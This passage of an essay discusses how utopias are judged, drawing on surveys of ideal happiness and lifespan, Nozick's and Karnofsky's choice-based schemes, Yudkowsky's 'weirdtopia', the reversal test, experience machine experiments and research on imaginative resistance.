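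The averages mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. Hornsey and colleagues also asked how long people would like to live. The median answer was 90 years if they aged normally. With a pill that gave them eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, though 29 per cent wanted to live for ever.

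An author who gives every citizen unbroken happiness therefore exceeds what more than nine in ten people in that study asked for. Lowering the happiness to 75 would not solve the problem, because individual answers differed so much from the averages. If everyone in a utopia died at 120, nearly a third of these people would lose the endless life they wanted, and if nobody could die, most of the others would live far longer than they had chosen.

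Some of the disagreement is between cultures. Hornsey and colleagues compared places influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, which they call holistic cultures, with the rest. In the second study, people in holistic cultures averaged about 72 across the five personal goods, and people elsewhere about 78. With the youth pill, the median lifespan people chose was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. But the two groups hardly differed when they rated their ideal society on nine qualities, including equality, crime and creativity. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that moderation may apply mainly to what people want for themselves, or that people find a perfect society harder to think about than a perfect life. If the second suggestion is right, surveys are a less useful way to learn about utopia.

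Anyone who would want to grieve when a friend dies has to choose less than 100 for happiness, so a lower score doesn't show that people want to be miserable. People may also have started from what is normal and adjusted a little. Ninety years is only slightly above current life expectancy in the countries surveyed, so it looks more like a modest improvement on the usual lifespan than a considered view about the best one. Part of the moderation may come from a failure to imagine anything very different.

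Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, found something similar with a different measure. They asked roughly 13,000 people in 49 countries how satisfied with life an "ideal or perfect person" would be, and only about 15 per cent chose the maximum. Ideals were higher in countries that were richer, more educated, more democratic and more individualistic, even after Krys and colleagues adjusted for people's current satisfaction. The question was about a person one might admire, which isn't quite the same as a life one wants. But the answers suggest that the appeal of a utopia of maximum happiness depends partly on culture, and that Western authors may not notice this.

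### Letting people choose

An obvious remedy is to describe a world with many ways of life. Nozick took this approach in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that introduced the experience machine. He lists about three dozen people, among them Socrates, Picasso, Emma Goldman and Frank Sinatra, adds "you, and your parents", and asks whether one kind of life is really best for all of them.

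He then proposes a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like, filled with whatever people you like. Everyone you put in it may then imagine a world of their own and move there, and so may the people in those worlds. If you make yourself an absolute monarch who exploits everyone else, your subjects will leave for a world without you. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live.

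Nobody can create worlds, so Nozick's practical version is a country in which people are free to found, join and leave communities. A minimal state protects everyone's rights and enforces contracts, but does little else. Communities can be as strict as their members wish, and one of them could be Walden Two. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) calls the result a meta-utopia because it is a setting for many communities and not itself a way of life. Nozick also meant this arrangement as an argument for the minimal state, which he had defended on the basis of rights earlier in his own book.

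Leaving is free in the thought experiment, but in a real country it costs money and requires somewhere to go. A minimal state would not tax the rich to help the poor move, so a member of an unpleasant community who has no money might have the right to leave but not the means. Another difficulty is that children don't choose the community they grow up in.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, proposed a similar scheme for a different reason. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he describes how culture used to determine what work people did and whom they married, until liberalism left them free to do as they liked so long as they harmed no one. But some people want to live among neighbours who keep strict rules, and personal liberty alone can't give them that. Someone who wants to live in a village without television needs the rest of the village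 to agree. Alexander imagines an archipelago where each island's community has its own rules. A central government keeps the peace between them, guarantees everyone's right to leave and makes sure that children know about the other islands.

Alexander identifies a gap in the freedom utopia that won Karnofsky's survey, which is that nobody can choose a shared way of life if each person chooses separately. David Chapman, in Meaningness' *Archipelago politics*, calls Alexander's essay brilliant but thinks separate islands cannot work, just as finding meaning in separate subcultures did not work.

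Karnofsky's version is a waiting room with four doors. Behind the first is the present world without evils such as disease, hunger and racism. Behind the second, everyone lives in constant pleasure. He includes this option as the radical end of his spectrum, though many readers think of it as a dystopia. The third leads to a world where nobody lacks food or medical care, and people devote themselves to science and to very ambitious art and games. A "song" there might consist of living through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage and its slow collapse, to hear one tune in a bar at exactly the right moment. People still have careers and still suffer jealousy and disappointment. The fourth world is much like the third, except that meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and kinder.

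Each citizen picks a door to one of four worlds and a rule for reconsidering. She can remember that she is free to return to the waiting room at any time, or she can forget the room and find herself back in it after ten years. People live long enough to try every door twice, for 60 or 70 years at a time, and anyone may design a new world and add it to the list. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although none of the four worlds satisfies him by itself.

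The doors remove the obstacles to leaving that exist in Nozick's scheme, since nobody is poor and no world runs out of land. Sand points out that theories of justice usually assume both scarcity and reasonable disagreement. Karnofsky gets rid of the scarcity so that the disagreement no longer matters much.

Separate choices can still conflict when people love each other. A woman who wants the third door may be married to a man who wants the second, and if each cares about living with the other, no pair of choices gives both of them what they want. Parents and their grown-up children can face the same problem. Someone might also want her work to matter to humanity as a whole, but behind a door it matters only to those who picked the same one. Someone who chooses to forget the waiting room lives for ten years in a world with no exit that she knows of, and Karnofsky adds that people who remember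 the room can't reliably convince her that it exists. She agreed to this beforehand, but during those years her position is much like that of a citizen in an old-fashioned utopia.

### The price of abstraction

Karnofsky himself sees a drawback in all such schemes, because a world of options is hard to picture. In Nozick's framework, for example, ordinary life depends on the community. Karnofsky calls this a kind of paradox, since a writer who emphasises choice leaves readers with nothing concrete to imagine, but describing a particular way of life risks putting them off.

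The freedom to leave also protects people from bad communities, but it doesn't ensure that good ones exist. If every island in the archipelago were dreary, people could leave but would have nowhere better to go. Nozick's answer was trial and error. He distinguished design devices, which build a society from a plan, from filter devices, which discard the failures among many attempts, and he thought people too complicated for design alone. Trial and error may be a sensible way to run a country, but it doesn't help a novelist, who has to design the island where the story takes place.

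A framework in which everyone gets whatever they choose also doesn't help anyone who wants to test a theory of value as Moore did, by inspecting the world the theory implies, because the framework doesn't specify which choices are good. Rawls's mathematician could found a community for counting grass, and by the framework's standard that would be a success. To judge whether her life went well, a reader would have to look at her life and apply some other theory.

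A writer could offer several concrete pictures of utopia rather than one or none. When readers asked Karnofsky for fiction that conveys what utopia might feel like, he suggested ordinary television about people who bake, sing or play football, such as *The Great British Baking Show*, *Glee* and *Ted Lasso*, with plots that seldom depend on violence or poverty. He advised trying more than one show, because nobody wants to live among people they don't like.

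### Societies without change

A utopia can also impose one way of life on later generations. In *Out of Utopia* (1958), the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf argued that all utopias, from Plato's *Republic* to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, are societies without change. In his account, everyone in a utopia accepts the same values and institutions, so nobody has the quarrels that might change them. People are born, grow up, work and die in repeating patterns that help keep the society as it is. Dahrendorf was mainly attacking fellow sociologists, above all Talcott Parsons, whose model of a stable society held together by shared values seemed to him just as imaginary as Plato's.

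Dahrendorf's claim that utopias do not change is not true of every book. Wells insisted as early as *A Modern Utopia* that a modern utopia must be "kinetic" and not static, and Sargent gives examples of utopias that change. But an author can easily say that a society is changing without showing anyone who wants to change it. If all the citizens in the book approve of their institutions, the reader has only the author's word that the society could change. Dahrendorf's point about agreement still holds in this form, and it suggests that a utopia needs at least a few characters who dislike it and whom the author takes seriously.

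The schemes based on choice do better here, because communities can change or close as their members come and go. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that anyone should choose a utopia in advance. He argues that many changes seem bad when people imagine everyone making them at once, but turn out well when different people make different choices and move a step at a time. He gives the example of sex, which many people now treat about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do. Those who want monogamy can generally still have it, and he thinks the change has been good on the whole.

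Some writers on the long-term future have turned this into a goal. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* recommends aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. It compares this to how a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life can still see the value of a good education. The proposal avoids prescribing a way of life for anybody. But *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that such proposals sound liberal in the abstract and risk becoming illiberal in practice, and recommends instead adapting the markets and democratic institutions that already correct errors and accommodate disagreement. The worry is reasonable, since somebody would have to decide which societies were well placed, and what to do about people who wanted a different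 future.

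## A better world that is strange to its readers

Karnofsky's third complaint, after dullness and sameness, was that utopias sound alien. Yudkowsky doesn't think authors should try to correct this. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) he argues that any future much better than the present would disturb people from today who arrived in it, and that utopias fail partly because their authors make them so reassuring.

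### Benjamin Franklin in the present

Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, so he would probably agree that life had improved. But Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He might react this way to women commanding soldiers, men marrying each other, and the number of people who never go to church.

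People now find this hard to believe because their own time seems normal to them. They see history as moving from absurd conditions, such as nearly everyone being a peasant, to sensible ones. Yudkowsky's evidence is how strange the past looks to us. In a film from 1950 a man may slap a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set fire to cats for entertainment. People from those times would presumably find our customs shocking too.

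He means that the good outcomes themselves would be upsetting, not that the world would have a dark secret or use cruel means to a good end. Utopian writers avoid this by describing something comfortable and safe, because they want to show how pleasant life would be if everybody adopted their politics. Orwell had already noticed that Swift's rational horses are mainly concerned with avoiding fuss.

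Some of the essay's readers thought Franklin would cope. One pointed out that he had wanted to be preserved in Madeira wine to see the future, and guessed that he would find the present less shocking than most people now alive do. Another recalled Darwin's reports of how quickly some islanders adapted to European life, and suggested studying real meetings between isolated societies and modern ones. Such meetings would be better evidence than a thought experiment. If most people got over the shock in a few months, Yudkowsky could still be right about how readers first react to a good world, and readers of a utopia usually don't get past their first reaction.

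### Weirdtopia

Yudkowsky tried to write a story set in such a world. Inventing a place that suited him seemed revoltingly self-indulgent, so he set out to invent one where he would be as out of place as Franklin would be in ours. He never deliberately made it worse, but he included any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. The resulting world has no science textbooks, and discussing science in public is rude in the same way as giving away the end of a film. This went against his belief that science should be public knowledge. Another rule brought back delays in travel and communication, so that distant places would be distant again.

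To his surprise, the result appealed to him more than any of his serious proposals, in which everything had been voluntary, with what he calls "clearly lighted exit signs". He started to think that textbooks might take the fun out of science, and that personal competition, which had appalled him, might be a legitimate motive. Perhaps his old ideal had attracted him because he lived in constant danger of death, and people who were less frightened would want something louder. He could not come up with a second world that had the same effect on him.

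In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky observes that a utopia and a dystopia both confirm the moral views their author started with. A libertarian enjoys a world of free enterprise and shudders at a world of meddling officials, and either way she concludes that she was right. He therefore suggests that other writers try writing a utopia, a dystopia and a *weirdtopia* side by side. The weirdtopia is arguably better than the utopia but offends the moral expectations of the person imagining it.

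Yudkowsky's worked example is the public understanding of science. In the utopia, everyone over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and great scientists are as famous as rock stars. In the dystopia, people consider science boring and possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, they keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises, and research groups hold fearsome initiation rites. A stranger may know only very basic science, but she will have made a revolutionary discovery in it by herself, and so will you, though you can't compare notes. Yudkowsky also wrote utopias and dystopias for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, and left the weirdtopias for readers to fill in.

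A novelist can invent any surprising world, but the third world shows something about value only if it is at least arguably better than the first, and that is much harder to write. Secret science would give everybody the pleasure of discovery, which only a few people have now, but it would also slow down medicine. One reader, asked what he would do with a guidebook to the rest of his life, said he would mostly leave it shut but might look up the cure for cancer. It is also doubtful whether finding something that thousands of others have already found is worth as much as finding it first.

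### How little the shock proves

Yudkowsky admits that most possible changes make the world worse and only a few discomforts come from things getting better. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs.

An invented example shows how serious this concession is. Suppose that 5 out of 100 radical changes would be improvements, and that people would be disturbed by all 5 of them and by 80 of the other 95. Then 5 of the 85 disturbing changes are improvements, or about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all the changes. A reader who is disturbed by a change therefore learns almost nothing from her discomfort about whether it is an improvement. Comfort would be more informative, because none of the 15 comfortable changes is an improvement.

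Not every improvement disturbs people. Hardly anyone would mind the end of hunger, for example. Yudkowsky's claim that a better world would disturb us is more plausible about whole societies than about single changes. A society several centuries ahead would differ from ours in thousands of ways, and at least some of the good differences would probably offend us. If an author finds nothing objectionable in the distant future she imagines, she has probably just described her own opinions.

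Franklin's horror might also be justified. When LessWrong reposted the essay as *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary*, one reader objected that the world has gone right only by somebody's standard, and probably not by that of the visitor from the past. Another complained that saying the world has "gone right" loses a lot of information, because some parts have gone right and others horribly wrong. If Franklin recoiled from nuclear weapons or factory farms, many people now would agree with him. Another example was Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist who despised democracy. He would be horrified by the present, but not surprised.

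The same discussion gives an example of shock without progress. A cold, dirty European peasant from about the year 1000 travels back a thousand years to ancient Rome, with its heated public baths. He is physically much better off there, but he is probably horrified that everyone worships many gods. His horror shows how different the two societies are, but not which is better.

Changing one's mind afterwards seems better evidence. Hanson told Yudkowsky that finding a world that violated his principles so seductive should make him doubt the principles. Another reader of the original essay had written that he would be disgusted and afraid if he woke up in a future where people normally had several romantic partners. Less than two years later, he preferred to live that way himself. A fellow reader called this a perfect illustration of Yudkowsky's point.

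But people also come to accept things that are bad for them. The man who had changed his mind suspected that his brain was still making up a flattering story about why. Yudkowsky worried that a world which fits one person too well might be a trap, and said it took serious effort not to be drawn in. Karnofsky notes that much of the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years a step at a time might feel fine about it. He therefore thinks it's reasonable to resist a very different world that one hasn't reached gradually. That seems right as practical advice, but people can get used to a gradual decline too, so the inhabitants' acceptance of a world doesn't show that it is good.

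### The reversal test

A more promising approach is to ask whether the reader's objection is only an attachment to how things are now. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

Psychologists have found many apparent cases of status quo bias. In one experiment, students filled in a questionnaire, received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and could then swap. The presents were assigned at random, so about half the students should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord give this result little weight, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which wouldn't be irrational. They prefer a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable supply and some an unreliable one. Researchers offered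 both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with an unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord's test is for proposals to change something that can go up or down. They ask anyone who thinks an increase would be bad whether a decrease would be bad too. If she says yes, she believes that the present level is better than anything on either side of it. Most levels are not better than those around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. She may be right, but she has to explain why, and if she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence.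 Many people think that raising it would have bad consequences, and hardly any want to lower it.

The long lives in Karnofsky's world of four doors are a good case for the test. Staying behind each door twice would take about 500 years, far longer than many people in the survey by Hornsey and colleagues wanted to live.

A reader who thinks that eighty healthy years are enough and more would be a mistake presumably would not want everyone to die at seventy either. She then has to explain why eighty is the best number, when it is roughly what people in rich countries already get and was not what they got in 1900. She might say that evolution has adapted humans to a life of this length. Bostrom and Ord accept such reasoning for the size of the heart, but evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make people happy. She might also say that longer lives would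 disrupt pensions and careers. They would, but the disruption would happen once and the benefits would continue.

She could also say that longer life is risky, because a dictator might rule for four centuries. That is a good reason, but she has to weigh it against possible gains that are just as hard to foresee. Or she might worry that by the age of 400 she would be a different person. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar worry about increasing intelligence by pointing out that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

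They also have a second version, the *double reversal test*, for people who object that making the change would itself do harm. In it, a poison in the water is about to cause mild brain damage, and doctors cancel it out with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. The equivalent for lifespan is a pollutant that threatens to take ten years off every life and a permanent treatment that adds ten. When the pollutant clears, people will live to ninety. If our reader wouldn't want to pollute the air again to keep them at eighty, she will find it hard to maintain that ninety is too long.

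None of this commits her to accepting a lifespan of 500 years. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain the best lifespan somewhere within it. The reader could accept 90 years, then 100, and stop at 150. But she would then have a reason for stopping there, or at least know that she needed one, and her objection to Karnofsky's world would no longer come from being used to 80.

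The reversal test works less well on Yudkowsky's world without textbooks. He hated the idea of making science less public but would gladly have made it more public than it is, as in his utopia, so he passes the test and nobody can accuse him of status quo bias. Yet by his own account he was attached to an ideal that the present world only partly meets. Much of what offends people in a described utopia probably offends them because it conflicts with an ideal of this kind. A socialist who dislikes a libertarian's paradise isn't clinging to the present, and the reversal test won't show whether she is right.

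### Leaving the experience machine

Philosophers have used the same kind of reversal on Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of delightful but simulated experiences. Most people refuse to plug in. Nozick took this to show that they value reality as well as pleasure, but people who merely disliked leaving their current lives would also refuse.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that they were already in the machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Among students told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose reality. The figure was 13 per cent among those told they were really prisoners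 in a maximum-security jail, and only 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. The Monaco result is his best evidence, since those students turned down a real and luxurious life. But each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. And if familiarity were all that mattered, nearly everyone should have stayed in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 13 per cent chose reality when De Brigard reversed the scenario, but it doesn't mention the prison. This omission makes the effect of reversal look much larger than it was.

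Reversing the story can also reverse the bias. If people favour whatever they have, De Brigard's students were biased towards the machine just as Nozick's readers were biased towards reality. Dan Weijers tried to remove both biases in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has been switched between a machine and reality without noticing, and has spent half his life in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said that the machine would be best for him. Of another 79 people, who read Nozick's original story, only 16 per cent would plug in.

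That is a difference of about 40 percentage points, but status quo bias accounts for only part of it. Weijers's later slides give results for the versions he tested in between. Removing distractions from Nozick's story made a difference of 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality added another 12. About a third of the people who refused Nozick's offer had ignored something he stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent of them thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, as his first version requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, professional philosophers make mistakes of this sort about as often as other people.

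Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris gets much more pleasure in the machine, so someone could value reality and still judge that the extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's prison case fits this, since far more people gave up reality when it meant being in jail. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

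So most people seem to think reality counts for something. Rowland's result can't show how much, because his subjects didn't have to give up anything for it. He also didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 said they thought so. Weijers's subjects did have to give up pleasure for reality, and they split almost evenly.

### What a newcomer would have to give up

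Attachment to family and friends may also explain why people stay where they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013), a philosopher at a conference learns that he is in an experience machine and takes a pill to see reality. It is like the world he knows but slightly duller. Nearly all his friends and family turn out to be in machines of their own or not to exist, and although his father is there, he isn't the man the philosopher knows as Dad. Weijers found that far more people chose the machine here than in Nozick's story. He presented the comparison as a case of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test and attributed the difference to status quo bias, but being with one's family is an excellent reason to go back to the machine.

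The philosopher Basil Smith made this objection in 2011, arguing that it is rational for people in these experiments to want to keep particular things of value, such as their friends and their home. Weijers (2019) tested the idea in *There's No Place Like Home* with a new story set in 2062. The machine offers a more enjoyable life that includes improved copies of the people you love, but no real company. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent thought that accepting would be best for them. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and the share who would accept rose to 68 per cent.

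In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) also looked at what sort of person would accept. People in the first survey were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, had recently felt depressed, or scored high on a measure of closed-mindedness. The last result is odd if people refuse because they fear anything new. The pattern may be an accident, because Weijers tested a great many variables without correcting for the number, and these three no longer predicted the answers when family and friends were already in machines.

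Making the technology less strange also helps. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill in *Nozick's experience machine*, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But the pill changes how people feel while leaving them in the real world, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the rise. De Brigard remains unpersuaded that reality matters, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he gives a dislike of risk as another reason people turn the machine down.

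The results about attachment probably carry over to utopias, but the results about reality don't, because a utopia's citizens live in the real world. A reader who asks whether she would move to a utopia has to imagine leaving her friends, her work and the places she knows. If this is why she says no, her answer is sensible, but it is weak evidence about how good life is for the people who live there, since they have friends and work of their own. Choosing for a stranger made a difference of 12 points in Weijers's experiment. Readers might likewise think better of a utopia if asked whether a child would be lucky to be born in it.

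Some futures would probably do badly on that question too. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inglis asked people to imagine that every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave it constant pleasure, like that of heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. Nobody in it leaves a family behind, so loyalty can't easily explain the answers. The subjects may have found the picture disgusting, or they may have imagined that the pleasure would become boring, although the story rules that out. A researcher could test how much of this was attachment to the present by telling people that everyone has always lived this way and asking whether they should switch the machines off.

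## Readers who do not take the author's word that a world is good

Inglis could tell people that everyone in an imagined future felt constant pleasure, but could not make them agree that the future was good. A utopian writer has the same problem. She normally decides the facts in her fiction, so if she writes that a city has no crime, it has none. But if she adds that the city is good, readers can reply that this is only her opinion.

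Philosophers call it *imaginative resistance* when readers will not or cannot accept a moral claim that a story stipulates. Most of their examples are about wicked acts, so applying their theories to utopias takes some care.

### Hume's objection and a traffic jam

David Hume described the problem in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He didn't mind old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners, but he could not enjoy a poem that describes vicious behaviour without any sign of blame. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. Philosophers now disagree about whether such readers are unable or unwilling to go along with the poet.

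The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* reprints a very short story that Brian Weatherson wrote in 2004 to show this resistance in readers. Jack and Jill hold up traffic by standing in the fast lane of a motorway to argue. A driver called Craig shoots them, and the traffic starts moving again. The narrator then says that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere out of the way. Readers easily accept the shooting and the traffic jam, but they find it hard to imagine that Craig was right, and they don't believe he was right even within the story.

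Kendall Walton, who helped to revive the subject in the 1990s, points out that imagining something is different from accepting that it is true in a story. A reader of *News from Nowhere* might say in an exam that Morris's characters are happy without ever having managed to imagine their happiness.

### Readers who cannot believe it

Walton explains this by arguing that moral facts depend on ordinary facts. In his standard example, Giselda kills her baby because it is a girl, and the narrator approves. Readers think the killing is wrong because of what Giselda did and why, and they can't conceive of it being right while those facts stay the same. Weatherson generalises this to claims that can be true only because of more basic facts. Once an author has supplied those facts, she can't add whatever conclusion she likes. The same thing happens outside morality. In another of Walton's examples,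 a comedian in a story tells a feeble knock-knock joke about a cow, and the author can't persuade readers that it is hilarious.

Readers seem able to judge for themselves whether a fictional city is good once the author has described its working hours, marriages and schools, because its goodness depends on these facts.

The claim that everyone is happy is harder to classify. Weatherson thinks that readers can resist claims about mental states too, and someone who watches the members of Walden Two play tennis may see no happiness in anything they do. But if happiness is only a pleasant feeling, an author can produce it with a drug, as Huxley does in *Brave New World*. Readers generally accept that his citizens enjoy the drug, but not that this makes the World State good.

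Readers are sure that Craig and Giselda did wrong, but few are sure that a utopia's communal meals and four-hour working day are bad. Mahtani, in *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict* (2012), argues that readers can resist a verdict even when it contradicts nothing they believe. She describes a character, Lucy, who does something morally ambiguous, and thinks readers would balk if the author just announced that Lucy was right. Most utopias are more like Lucy's case than Craig's, because readers have no settled view about whether the customs would make for a good life, and they don't form one just because the author says the world is good.

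An author can also convey a verdict without announcing it by choosing words that imply it. Hume noticed that the people who first used "charity" as a word of praise taught others to be charitable more effectively than any lawgiver who wrote down "be charitable" as a rule. Readers will not object if an author calls her citizens kind, but they will want to see whether the citizens' actions deserve the word.

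Kathleen Stock argued in 2005 that readers lack context. If every girl in Giselda's town faced a life of slavery, they might be able to imagine that she did right. Critics reply that readers take a story like this to be complete, so their resistance to the version without slavery still needs explaining. If Stock is right, utopian writers should explain more. Yet many of them explain a great deal, often through a guide who justifies one institution after another, and readers like Orwell remained unmoved.

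### Readers who refuse

In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, Gendler (2000) argued that readers resist mainly because they are unwilling. To show that people can imagine even the impossible, she wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. Readers can follow it by attending to one part at a time. She reasoned that if they can do that, they could also imagine that Giselda did right, so they must not want to.

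Gendler's explanation of why readers don't want to imagine that something they find wrong is right begins with how people read realistic fiction. They bring facts to it, such as the laws of physics, and they learn facts from it, as when someone learns about thyroid disease from a novel set in a hospital. When a narrator approves of infanticide, readers feel that the author is asking them to adopt that opinion in real life too, and they refuse. They then treat the narrator as a person with objectionable views instead of a source of facts about the story. In 2006 Gendler revised the theory to give less weight to what readers want.

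The theory suits utopias well, because their authors usually want readers to apply the story's opinions to the real world. Bellamy was recommending socialism, and Skinner behavioural science. Stock later proposed that resistance arises with persuasive fiction like this. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, for example, Stowe implies that the events would be wrong if they were real. A utopian author likewise implies that the society would be good if it were real, and a reader who already disagrees with the politics won't believe it.

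But unwillingness doesn't easily explain the most interesting complaints. Orwell wanted socialism, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky went looking for a future they could like, but they still weren't convinced. Gregory Currie's theory may help explain why. He holds that to imagine approving of something, a reader needs a desire of her own to build on. Orwell certainly wanted to abolish poverty, but he may have had no desire for the life that Wells put in its place.

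Readers sometimes accept a story's moral judgment because they don't notice that there is anything to judge. Bradford Skow's example is *My Side of the Mountain* (1959), a children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old runs away to live in a hollow tree in the Catskills. Months later his father finds him, is impressed, and goes home the next day without him. On first reading, Skow didn't wonder whether this was good parenting. He concludes that readers resist a story's moral judgment only when they are thinking about whether it is correct. Readers of a utopia are nearly always thinking about that, since it is the point of the book. They might accept the same village if it were just the place where an adventure story begins.

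How much a reader's resistance shows about value depends on its cause. If she understands all the facts about a city and finds nothing in them that makes it good, her resistance is some evidence against the author's idea of a good life. It is much weaker evidence if it comes from disliking the author's politics. Resistance can also come from prejudice. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences come to side with wicked men in fiction, such as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, much more readily than with equally wicked women. If Clavel-Vazquez is right, resistance depends partly on the villain's sex, which has no bearing on whether the villain's acts are wrong.

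### Experiments on genre

Some philosophers, including Cain Todd, doubt that imaginative resistance exists outside philosophers' examples. They think stories like Giselda's seem strange because they have no context. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada tested both sides of this dispute in two studies, reported in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (2014).

In the first, students at the University of Michigan read a short story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos loves Larisa and tricks her into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity. Her mother appeals to Zeus, who declares that Hippolytos acted justly. The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who disagreed with Zeus were less likely to say that the trick was right in the world of the story (a correlation of 0.50), and found this harder to imagine (0.39). So their real moral opinions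 affected what they accepted in fiction. But familiarity with Greek mythology mattered at least as much. Students who said they knew the myths better more readily accepted that the trick was right in the story (0.52) and found this easier to imagine (0.54). However, only 33 of the 107 students answered the question about familiarity, and those who know the myths may be more practised readers.

In the second study, an experiment, thirty Americans recruited online each read two versions of nearly the same story. One was supposedly an excerpt from a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, and the other from an Aztec creation myth. In both there is only darkness, a religious leader announces that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light, and a mother reluctantly hands over her newborn daughter. Participants rated how far they agreed that the mother did the right thing in the world of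 the story. The average was 3.03 out of 7 for the Texan mother and 4.17 for the Aztec one. They agreed about equally that each mother *believed* she was doing right (5.60 and 5.93), so they weren't confusing her belief with what was true in the story.

The experiment was small, but Mark Phelan replicated the result in 2017. It shows that genre, or something that goes with it, changes what readers will accept. But 4.17 is barely above the middle of the scale and individual answers varied widely, so the experiment doesn't show that readers happily accept child sacrifice in a myth.

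It is also unclear what the genre changed. Liao and colleagues think that each genre has its own conventions about what can be true in a story, including what can be right. But readers of a myth may assume that the gods are real and that the sun won't return without the sacrifice, whereas they would probably think a Texan preacher who said this was deluded. If so, they are applying their ordinary morality to different facts. The second possibility matters more for utopias, because readers might reject an invented city by their usual moral standards after assuming facts that the author never mentioned.

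Later research found that people vary a great deal in how strongly they resist. Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the unimaginable*, developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency, and its results were highly consistent. A researcher in the field reports in a blog post, also called *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, that when people hear about Giselda, some say they can imagine anything and others don't even want to think about it. Hanna Kim, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart found in 2019 that resistance depends on how weird a claim is, not on whether it is a moral claim. If that is right, readers might resist imagining a utopia with peculiar customs even if they have no moral objection to them.

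### The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas

The narrator of Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) knows that readers won't take her word that Omelas is good. The story is only a few pages long and has no named characters. It opens with a summer festival in Omelas, a city by the sea, with processions, music and children exercising their horses before a race. The narrator then stops to ask how anyone can describe joy. She insists that the citizens are intelligent, passionate adults, and blames artists for teaching people that happiness is stupid. She sums up their attitude as "Only pain is intellectual, only evil interesting."

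She wishes she could convince the reader, and since she can't suit everybody, she invites readers to furnish the city themselves. It may have underground trains and washing machines, or none of that. Readers who find it too goody-goody can add an orgy. She considers a drug that isn't habit-forming, then beer for people with more modest tastes. This is an ingenious way to avoid describing one way of life for everyone, but she provides very few of the facts on which the city's goodness would depend. She admits that she doesn't know its laws, though she is sure that nobody there feels guilt.

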